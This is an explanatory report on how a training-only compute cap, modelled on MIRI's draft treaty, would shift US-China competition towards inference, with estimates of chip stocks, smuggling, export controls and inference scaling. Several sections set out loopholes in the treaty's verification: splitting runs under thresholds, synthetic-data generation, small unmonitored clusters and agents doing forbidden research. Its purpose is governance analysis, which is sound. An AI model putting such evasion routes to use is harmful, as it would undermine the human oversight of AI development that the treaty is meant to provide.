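# Inference and deployment under a training-only cap on AI: the United States and China

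## What a training cap limits and what it leaves free

A training-only cap on AI is an agreed limit on how much computation anyone may spend on creating or improving AI models, but not on running them. The researchers who propose such caps mostly want to hold off AI systems far more capable than people. They focus on computation because a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips to build, and governments can count chips. If a cap took hold, the United States and China could no longer compete by building ever larger models, and would compete instead in using the models that exist. The United States has far more AI chips, while China has made rapid adoption of AI a national aim. A government weighing a cap therefore has to judge whether the advantage would pass to whoever deploys AI most widely, and which of the two countries that would be. The answer depends largely on whether chips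 or users run short first. A country is capacity-bound if it lacks the chips for the AI work its firms and agencies want done, and adoption-bound if it has chips to spare but too few users ready to use them.

### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the text a user types. Training is the computation that sets the weights. It usually begins with pre-training, in which the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model, has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Post-training then changes the same weights for narrower purposes. One form is fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of worked examples. Another is reinforcement learning,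 in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or an automatic test scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Inference means running a finished model without changing its weights. The model might answer a question, translate a document or, as an agent, carry out a multi-step task with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Users can often get better results from the same model by using more computation on each task, which is called inference scaling.

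Developers measure both training and inference in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition. A training cap normally limits the total number of FLOP, not the speed of the computation, which is measured in FLOP per second.

By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six operations per weight per token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Pre-training a model with 20 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Running the finished model needs only the prediction, so each token it writes takes about 4 × 10^10 FLOP and an answer of a thousand tokens about 4 × 10^13. The training run used as much computation as 24 billion such answers. A service that gave a billion answers a day would use more computation on inference than on training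 within a month.

### Reading the MIRI draft

A detailed example of a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary on its articles. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to hold off superintelligence, potentially for decades. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two countries, would decide by consensus, and a technical body under it would carry out inspections.

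The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, just above the example in the previous paragraphs. It also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Runs between 10^22 FLOP and these limits need approval. The developer must give the technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP, and must get written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, so either country can refuse. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can pause it. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. The body can also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

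These ceilings are deliberately set well below the frontier. By the figures in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and a run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

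MIRI's researchers chose a low cap because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and because training methods keep improving. They use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and suspect the true rate is faster. They imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after they wrote. At threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years later would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 took. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which would otherwise let the same number of FLOP produce a stronger model every year.

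Inspectors cannot see FLOP from outside a building, so the draft governs chips as well. It measures them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Anyone with a connected group of chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, must keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The owner may keep ownership of the chips and continue using them remotely.

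The figure of 16 follows from the FLOP thresholds. At 8-bit precision an H100 does about twice as many operations per second as at 16-bit. If the chips do useful work half the time, 16 of them perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. On those assumptions, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored group could therefore do the small runs that need no approval, but a forbidden run would be too slow to be practical. The drafters expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to locate, but think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16.

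At the same speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 100,000 would reach it in under three hours if the work divided perfectly. Under such a cap, a company that owns hundreds of thousands of chips would have almost no legal training for them to do. Nearly all of them would become part of the country's inference fleet, meaning all the chips its companies and agencies can use to run models, whether at home or rented abroad.

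Although the treaty would permit inference, some of its less prominent articles would affect how many chips are available for it. Sales of AI chips between member countries would get a presumption of approval, which would be hard to reconcile with current American controls on chip sales to China. The Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, while allowing for replacements and modest expansion. Research on faster or more efficient AI chips would become restricted research.

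### How the draft treats inference

Existing services may continue, provided inspectors can tell what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, inspectors can do this fairly well, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to the weights over very fast connections, while chips that only run a model need to exchange much less data. Inspectors could connect groups of chips with slow cables, which would limit them to little besides inference. They could also monitor power use and rerun samples of the declared work to see if the results match. If these measures do not give enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off.

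Checking what inference is used for is much harder. Scher and colleagues write that it is far easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, and that it is unclear how hard monitoring inference would be. Their framework concentrates on training, and "controls on inference would require more invasive measures". They left inference alone because, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem enough to bring superintelligence much closer. They think governments would have to control both training and inference once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could automate a large part of AI development.

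That judgement is now more than a year old. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain" and asks for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and has commercial interests in the shape of any such rule, but the MIRI team named the same development as the point where a training-only design stops being enough. A cap signed in 2027 would start from stronger models than the draft was written for.

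### Which activities count as training

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which are chiefly its weights. Methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as writing better prompts, fall outside this definition.

| Activity | Does it change weights? | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Training. For a model from before the agreement, approval above 10^22 FLOP and a ban above 10^23 |
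| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Training, under the same limits as fine-tuning |
| Making synthetic data | No | Inference. Training a model on the data counts as training |
| Experiments | Sometimes | Training if weights change. The research rules can forbid an experiment of any size |
| Serving users | No | Inference, with no FLOP limit |
| Running agents | No | Inference, with no FLOP limit. The research rules still apply to the work the agents do |

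Serving users is the easy case. A firm may answer any number of questions a day, provided that any group of chips above the size limit is in a declared facility. The other rows of the table involve some difficult accounting.

In reinforcement learning, much of the computation can go into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and that step is ordinary inference until someone uses the scores to change the weights. The attempts belong to the training run on a natural reading of "any computational process", so their FLOP count towards the limit. But an inspector would have trouble telling slowly connected chips that generate attempts from chips that serve customers. MIRI accepts that the rules for counting FLOP still need work.

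A training cap does not count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text or worked solutions that one model writes for another to learn from. A developer could use 10^25 FLOP to have a powerful existing model write mathematics problems with solutions, then train a new model on the best of them with 10^23 FLOP, and only the 10^23 would count as a training run. The draft lists data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models", so the technical body could keep a particular technique off its approved list, but that list applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP. How much this method could improve the new model is a question for later.

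The draft's definition of training includes large searches over training settings if they update weights. But the thresholds apply to each run, and the articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Ten rounds of fine-tuning at 9 × 10^21 FLOP each would together come close to the post-training ceiling without one request for approval. To close this gap, Scher and colleagues rely on other articles, which restrict research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as training methods meant to evade the thresholds. They would enforce these rules through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, which require far more judgement than counting chips.

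Running agents is the activity that has grown most since people began drafting such caps, and the weights test clearly permits it. A company may run any number of copies of an agent. An agent that keeps notes and reads them later gets better at its job without any training as the draft defines it. If the company uses the agent's record to adjust the weights, that is training. Agents that do AI research are a harder case. Running them is inference, but a country that let its companies use agents for forbidden research would presumably break the research articles, and inspectors would need to know what the agents were working on to detect the violation.

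### The models that already exist

A drafter must also decide what happens to models that already exist when the cap takes effect. This choice has the largest effect on how the United States and China would compare afterwards.

The MIRI draft allows existing models to remain in use. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues judge that nobody could feasibly stop people using the ones whose weights are public. Anyone with enough chips can download and run open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The draft also allows private models to remain in use, and their owners may continue post-training them up to the ceiling for old models.

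Because the cap is so far below the frontier, letting countries keep running their existing models would nearly freeze the ranking. Suppose that when the agreement takes effect, the leading country's best model took 10^27 FLOP to train and its rival's best took 10^26. The leader can keep running its model. The rival is not allowed to train an equal, because 10^27 is a thousand times the cap, and the research restrictions are meant to stop anyone from matching it with less compute. When they wrote, Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under their agreement, a lead of that kind could last as long as the agreement did. They list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, which is a fair description of the lead American companies would have built by continuing,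 but much less so of the lead they already have.

The freeze would be imperfect because weights can leak or be stolen, the technical body can grant exceptions, and a rival might learn something from a stronger model's outputs. The permission would also give every company a reason to finish its largest run before the deadline. Negotiators could weaken this incentive by admitting only models that existed on some earlier date, but they would then need a way to verify a model's age.

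The alternative is to allow only models trained under the cap to run. Both countries would then use models trained with at most 10^24 FLOP, at around a million dollars per training run, using techniques from one shared list. The models would be similar in quality but not necessarily identical. MIRI points out that a smaller run can produce the stronger model if it uses better data and algorithms. One side might know things the other does not, but it would struggle to keep them secret while the other side's inspectors approved its runs. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of verification. With the models roughly equal, the comparison between the countries would depend on how many copies each could run and how well each used them.

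That version has greater drawbacks. Companies would have to withdraw the models their customers now use and replace them with weaker ones. Someone would have to check which model each chip was running, which is itself a control on inference. Open-weight models from before the cap would keep running on small groups of chips that no inspector visits.

The level of the cap also matters. If the two countries' best models took 10^27 and 10^26 FLOP to train, as in the earlier example, and existing models stay in use, a cap of 10^27 lets the rival train up to the leader's level and close the gap, provided it has the chips and the skill. A low cap that leaves existing models in use would instead preserve whatever lead existed at signing. Whether a training-only cap favours one country therefore depends on the level of the cap and on whether existing models stay in use.

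### Where matters stood in early December 2026

No country has accepted a cap on training computation, and the MIRI researchers said in 2025 that the political will for the cap they proposed did not yet exist. MIRI sketches a gradual route in which the United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking AI chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits on training only after that. The steps the two governments took in the autumn of 2026 resemble the secure channels but do not include notice of training runs.

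The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs at the summit in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

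Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also recalled Trump's reluctance in September to add guardrails that might lose the United States its lead. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the meeting Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The one substantive point came afterwards, when Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions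 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule covers how armed forces use models, which a training-only cap would leave free.

In the same week, American chip policy moved in the opposite direction from the MIRI draft. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, which he called a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few as it tried to build its own. Because the same chips train and run models, such controls restrict Chinese inference as well as training.

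US proposals for "pacing" AI are not training caps either. None of Amodei's five principles is a FLOP ceiling. He wants legislation with risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement and a broader principle of pacing the frontier. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and Reuters lists their unfinished business as a set of tariff cuts and the fate of the tariff truce.

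## Counting the chips each country could use for inference

Under a low cap such as MIRI's, nearly every large AI chip in a country would end up running models. A comparison of the United States and China therefore has to start with how many chips each has and how much work those chips can do. The size of an inference fleet is:

chips installed × performance per chip × share used for inference × utilisation, plus capacity rented abroad

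Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's capacity that it delivers in use. Suppose a country has a million chips, each half as fast as an H100, and runs 60% of them on inference at 50% utilisation. It has 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 150,000 H100-equivalents at work. If its firms also keep 50,000 H100s busy in foreign data centres, the total is 200,000. Analysts can estimate the number and performance of chips fairly well. They know much less about what owners use them for, and very little about how much capacity Chinese firms rent abroad.

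### How many chips each country has

The most thorough public counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that pieces together chip sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and customs records. Its *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed at 8-bit precision. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on that measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

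*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimates that the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates 17.1 million. The higher figure fits the data in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), where Google held about 5 million at the end of 2025, or roughly a quarter of the total.

The stock has grown a lot since. In a September 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would ship 23 million H100-equivalents during 2026. Google's chips added about 3 million more in the second and third quarters, based on shipments listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. With Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the remaining quarters, the world total should reach 50 million or a little more by the end of December. This total is a sum of estimates, and buyers will not have installed all of the newest chips by then.

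Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so customs records can show where the chips go next. Based on those records, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Citing the same research, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. If the total is 50 million H100-equivalents, the United States has 36 to 39 million and China has about 5 million.

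A bottom-up count gives China fewer chips. By the end of 2025, Chinese firms had legally bought or domestically made 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips add 660,000, by a median estimate, and Huawei's 2026 output adds 880,000, for a total of 2.7 million. That total excludes chips smuggled this year and the output of other Chinese chipmakers, whose combined volume one broker put at about half of Huawei's in 2025. Including them brings the total to between 3 and 4 million.

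A fair range for China is therefore 3 to 5 million chips, against 36 to 39 million for the United States. The ratio is about nine to one, but could be as low as seven or as high as thirteen. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) earlier put the US share of the world's AI computing power at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to one.

These shares are by location, and shares by owner differ. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, some of it in data centres abroad. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled and rented chips. Most leading AI developers own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of theirs from the big cloud companies.

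### Figures that mislead

Published totals differ by far more than this range, usually because their compilers counted different things. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, when the whole world had installed at most half that many. The figure comes from a list of 746 AI clusters and makes sense only if many of them were still planned. Counting planned capacity would also inflate the figure for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it runs 81,000 H100-equivalents today, but an unconfirmed second phase could take the campus to 50 buildings.

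Comparing speeds at different numerical precisions causes larger errors. China's programme to move computing to its inland provinces aimed for a national capacity of 300 EFLOPS in 2025, or 3 × 10^20 operations per second, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). The target refers to 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 does about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the target equals roughly 4.5 million H100s. Dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed would wrongly give 150,000. The same mistake is possible with Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, which does 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 4-bit precision. That matches the H100's 8-bit speed, but at 8-bit precision the Ascend is half as fast.

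Counting chips without weighting them by performance overstates China's share, which is about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but 10% by performance. Counting electricity overstates it even more, because older and weaker chips use more power for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11% of world capacity in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents, using the same ownership data. Forecasters also mix up a year's purchases with the whole stock. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if nobody sold or smuggled American chips to China. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) put the ratio at about 11 with smuggling. Both ratios compare new purchases, not the total stock of chips in each country.

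### Why running models needs a different count

Peak arithmetic speed is a good guide to how fast a chip can train a model but a poorer guide to how fast it can run one. A language model runs in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and rereads the model's weights from memory for each token.

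An Ascend 950DT reads 4 terabytes of memory a second and does 10^15 8-bit operations a second. If the model with 20 billion weights from the earlier example is stored at one byte per weight, the chip takes 5 milliseconds to read the weights but only 0.04 milliseconds to do the 4 × 10^10 operations for one token. With a single user, its arithmetic circuits would sit idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by generating tokens for many users on each pass through the weights, and on these figures they could serve about 125 users before arithmetic became the limit. But the chip also has to store and reread a separate record of each conversation, which takes up memory and reading time.

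Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips count the same in H100-equivalents because they have the same arithmetic capacity, but the H200 has more and faster memory. It generates up to 1.9 times as much text with the same model, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing. Memory size matters as well as speed. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A server with eight H200s can hold all of it, but one with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes, so the operator must compress the model or split it across servers.

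Huawei's 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed, but up to 8% by memory speed. Epoch AI's median estimate has Huawei making 750,000 chips that read 1.6 terabytes a second, 430,000 that read 3.2 and 320,000 that read up to 4, for a total of about 3.9 million terabytes a second. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, and its B300 reads 8 terabytes a second, so Nvidia's total is at least 47 million. The Ascend 950DT and the B300 have about the same memory speed per dollar if the Ascend costs the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes.

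Real performance also depends on how quickly chips pass data to each other and how good the software is, and Nvidia has the advantage in both. Huawei's software is much less mature and leaves more of each chip unused. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which takes memory and links between chips into account. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. H100-equivalents therefore understate how good the newest Nvidia systems are at inference, and most of those systems go to American buyers. The unit also undercounts Huawei's memory, and it is not clear which error is larger.

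Scattered chips are also more useful for inference than for training. A company training a frontier model wants all its chips in one tightly connected cluster, so the size of the largest site matters a lot. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That gap matters much less for inference, because one copy of a model usually fits on a server of eight chips or a rack of 72. A hundred small sites can serve as many users as one large site, as long as each can hold the model.

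Old chips stay useful for the same reason. Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100's generation, date from 2022, and IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on them in December 2025. Companies have used past generations for frontier training for roughly four years, and chips too slow for training can still run inference after that. Both countries' fleets therefore include many of the chips they bought years ago. This helps China somewhat more, since a larger share of its chips are old or weak.

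### Where China's chips come from

Huawei is China's main domestic supplier. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. Even at the edges of its uncertainty ranges, Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to exceed 6% of Nvidia's output. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used the two companies' published plans and reached a similar figure of about 4%, even assuming that Huawei could make as many as two million chips in 2026.

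The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. American export controls cover it, and China is only starting to make its own. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are a version designed for prefill that uses slower, more plentiful memory. Most of the rest depend on smuggled parts and a stockpile of South Korean memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

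Part of Huawei's past production also came from abroad. According to RAND's commentary, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million Ascend processor dies, enough for roughly a million H100-equivalents, for a company that turned out to be acting for Huawei. Huawei cannot easily obtain more dies this way.

China's imports of American chips have depended on decisions in both Washington and Beijing. Nvidia designed the H20 in 2024 to meet American export rules, cutting its arithmetic speed to about a sixth of the H200's. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington began requiring licences in April 2025. Those chips amount to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates their usefulness for inference, since RAND describes the H20 as optimised for deployment. Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then imposed its own restrictions on H20 imports.

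In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would approve sales of the far more powerful H200 chip. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales have not reached that scale. The US Treasury secretary said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s.

Smuggling has added more to China's computing power than the legal trade in H20s did. Epoch AI researchers counted the diverted chips in indictments and press reports and, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the trade, estimated that about 530,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. They also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each sells, which gave about 700,000. Their combined estimate, published in *Diversion and resale* (2026), is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to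 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips they are not allowed to buy. In April 2026 Epoch AI described renting foreign cloud capacity as generally permitted under American rules, subject to checks on users and uses. The Commerce Department's restrictions of 16 November now cover some overseas data centres that rent to Chinese firms. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips China owns and the chips smuggled there exclude rented capacity. Rented capacity could matter much more to China than to the United States. If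 Chinese firms rented 500,000 H100-equivalents from American companies, they would add an eighth to a Chinese stock of 4 million and take less than 2% from an American stock of 37 million. Washington can cut off rented capacity much faster than it can recover a chip already in China.

### Idle chips in China, missing power in America

Only chips that are running add to a country's inference capacity. In 2025 Chinese and foreign newspapers reported that many AI data centres built with local-government backing were largely idle, because their owners had few customers, their chips did not suit the work available, or the sites were too far from users. If a fifth of a Chinese stock of 4 million H100-equivalents stood idle, 800,000 would be unused, close to a year of Huawei's output. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, so some chips in China evidently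 belong to owners who cannot use them while other companies need more. Authorities could bring these chips into use by pooling them, which is easier for inference than for training.

A lack of overall demand seems unlikely to leave chips idle in either country. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

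Electricity is a bigger problem for the United States than for China. China has several times the generating capacity of the United States, and McGuire counts electricity among the areas where China equals or surpasses America. In 2024 American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours and Chinese ones about 140, according to *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The American figure is equivalent to an average draw of 21 to 26 gigawatts.

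By a rough calculation, Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, draw 8 gigawatts at full load. Servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double that, to 16 or 17. If three quarters of the chips go to the United States, they need about 12 gigawatts, half of what all American data centres used in 2024. Chip counts are based on deliveries, so they include chips that are waiting for a building or a grid connection. If a quarter of the about 22 million H100-equivalents that the United States is adding in 2026 were waiting for power, its working stock would be about 31 million instead of 37 million, and the ratio of its stock to China's would fall from nine to eight.

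China's chips need more power than an H100 to do the same work. Horinger's servers use 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 with its surrounding equipment. China has enough electricity to cover the difference, but abundant power does not let it make more memory.

### What a cap would free

A training cap would let companies move chips from research and training to inference. In an invented example, one country has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for research and training, while the other has 15 and uses 7.5 for the same purposes. That leaves 40 and 7.5 units for inference, a ratio of 5.3. If a cap frees four fifths of the computing power used for research and training, the first country gains 48 units for inference, for a total of 88, and the second gains 6, for a total of 13.5. The ratio rises to 6.5.

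If a country uses a share *r* of its chips for research and training, and the cap frees a fraction *f* of those chips for inference, its inference capacity grows by a factor of 1 + *f* × *r* / (1 − *r*). The country with the larger research share gains proportionally more. If both countries have the same research share, the ratio of their inference capacities doesn't change. If the cap frees all the research and training chips, that ratio becomes the ratio of total chips, here 100 to 15, or 6.7.

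Good figures for *r* are scarce. Epoch AI divides the big American cloud companies' use of chips into renting them to customers, running their own AI laboratories, and powering products such as search and advertising, and calls the ranking of the three "quite unclear". The leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to an estimate by You. If they used half of America's and gave 60% of it to research and training, that work would use 30% of the national total. Other firms train models too, so the true share is higher, but many of their runs would be small enough to continue under a cap. A 60% research share for the whole United States therefore looks too high.

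China could well use a larger share of its chips for training than America does. A training run that takes up 2% of a fleet of 100 units would take up 13% of a fleet of 15. According to RAND's commentary, China can still concentrate its limited chips on a few important projects. McGuire expected Chinese companies to use imported Nvidia chips mainly for training.

The table applies the calculation to 37 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 4 million for China, near the middle of the ranges above. It still assumes each country's research share and that the cap frees four fifths of research compute. Capacity is in millions of H100-equivalents and does not account for utilisation or rented chips.

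| Research share, US and China | US inference capacity, before and after | Chinese inference capacity, before and after | Ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 14.8 → 32.6 | 2.0 → 3.6 | 7.4 → 9.0 |
| 50% and 50% | 18.5 → 33.3 | 2.0 → 3.6 | 9.3 → 9.3 |
| 30% and 50% | 25.9 → 34.8 | 2.0 → 3.6 | 13.0 → 9.7 |

The starting ratios differ widely, but after the cap they all fall between 9.0 and 9.7, close to the ratio of total chips. To estimate how the two countries would compare after a cap, a negotiator therefore needs good chip counts more than good data on how companies divide their chips today. In the last row, which is perhaps the most realistic, the cap narrows the American lead in inference.

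The ratio could change if the cap freed different fractions of research chips in the two countries. If it freed only two fifths of China's research chips, because Chinese firms kept more of them on permitted experiments or hid some, the ratio in the middle row would be about 12.

The freed chips would already have power, which is an advantage for the United States because new chips would have to wait for grid connections. The gain is still modest compared with normal growth. With half of all chips in research, a cap would give a one-time 1.8-fold increase in inference capacity. According to the Stanford report, the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the cap would give each country about six months' worth of growth.

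Export policy could change the ratio far more. If China received the three million H200s in McGuire's scenario, its stock would rise from 4 to 7 million and the ratio would fall from about nine to just over five, or slightly lower if those chips came out of American orders. MIRI's draft would presume approval for chip sales between members. One indication of what freer trade might do is IFP's estimate that selling China the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, would cut the American advantage in newly acquired computing power in 2026 from 31 times to less than four times.

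## How much more a larger inference fleet delivers from the same model

American firms and agencies have about nine times as many chips as China, so they can run more copies of a model at once or let each copy use more computation on its task. The number of tasks a fleet completes is its capacity divided by the computation per task, so using more computation on some tasks leaves less for others.

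If a model uses 100 times as much computation on each task, the same chips complete 1% as many tasks (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. At 100 times the computation per task, they could run only tens of thousands. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that training is like sending an employee through school, while inference is like giving the employee more time to do a job. The employer pays for the schooling only once but pays for the extra time on every job.

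According to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much output. This holds as long as each extra copy has a separate task to do, which depends on how many people want to use the model. By contrast, the gain from having the model think harder varies a lot from task to task.

### What harder thinking is worth

According to Ord, ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, though gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. This exchange rate comes from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson for Epoch AI, which covered techniques such as drawing many answers from a model and having it reason step by step. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their warning that techniques and subjects vary too much for precise numbers.

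If a tenfold increase in inference is worth *m* times more pre-training, a fleet *n* times larger is worth *m* raised to the power log₁₀ *n*, provided its owner uses all of it to do more computation on each task. For a fleet 6.5 times larger, log₁₀ *n* is 0.81, so the gain is 3^0.81, or 2.4, if *m* is 3, and 10^0.81, or 6.5, if *m* is 10. If the owner runs more copies instead, the fleet does 6.5 times as many tasks. An even split would give 2.5 times as many tasks with 2.5 times the computation on each.

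The larger fleet's gain of 2.4 to 6.5 times is worth roughly four to eight months of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024. Ord cites an estimate that pre-training computation grew about fivefold a year over that period, and MIRI uses an estimate that better methods made each FLOP worth about three times as much every year. Together they amount to a fifteenfold gain each year. Pre-training computation has grown more slowly since, so the advantage is now worth somewhat more time.

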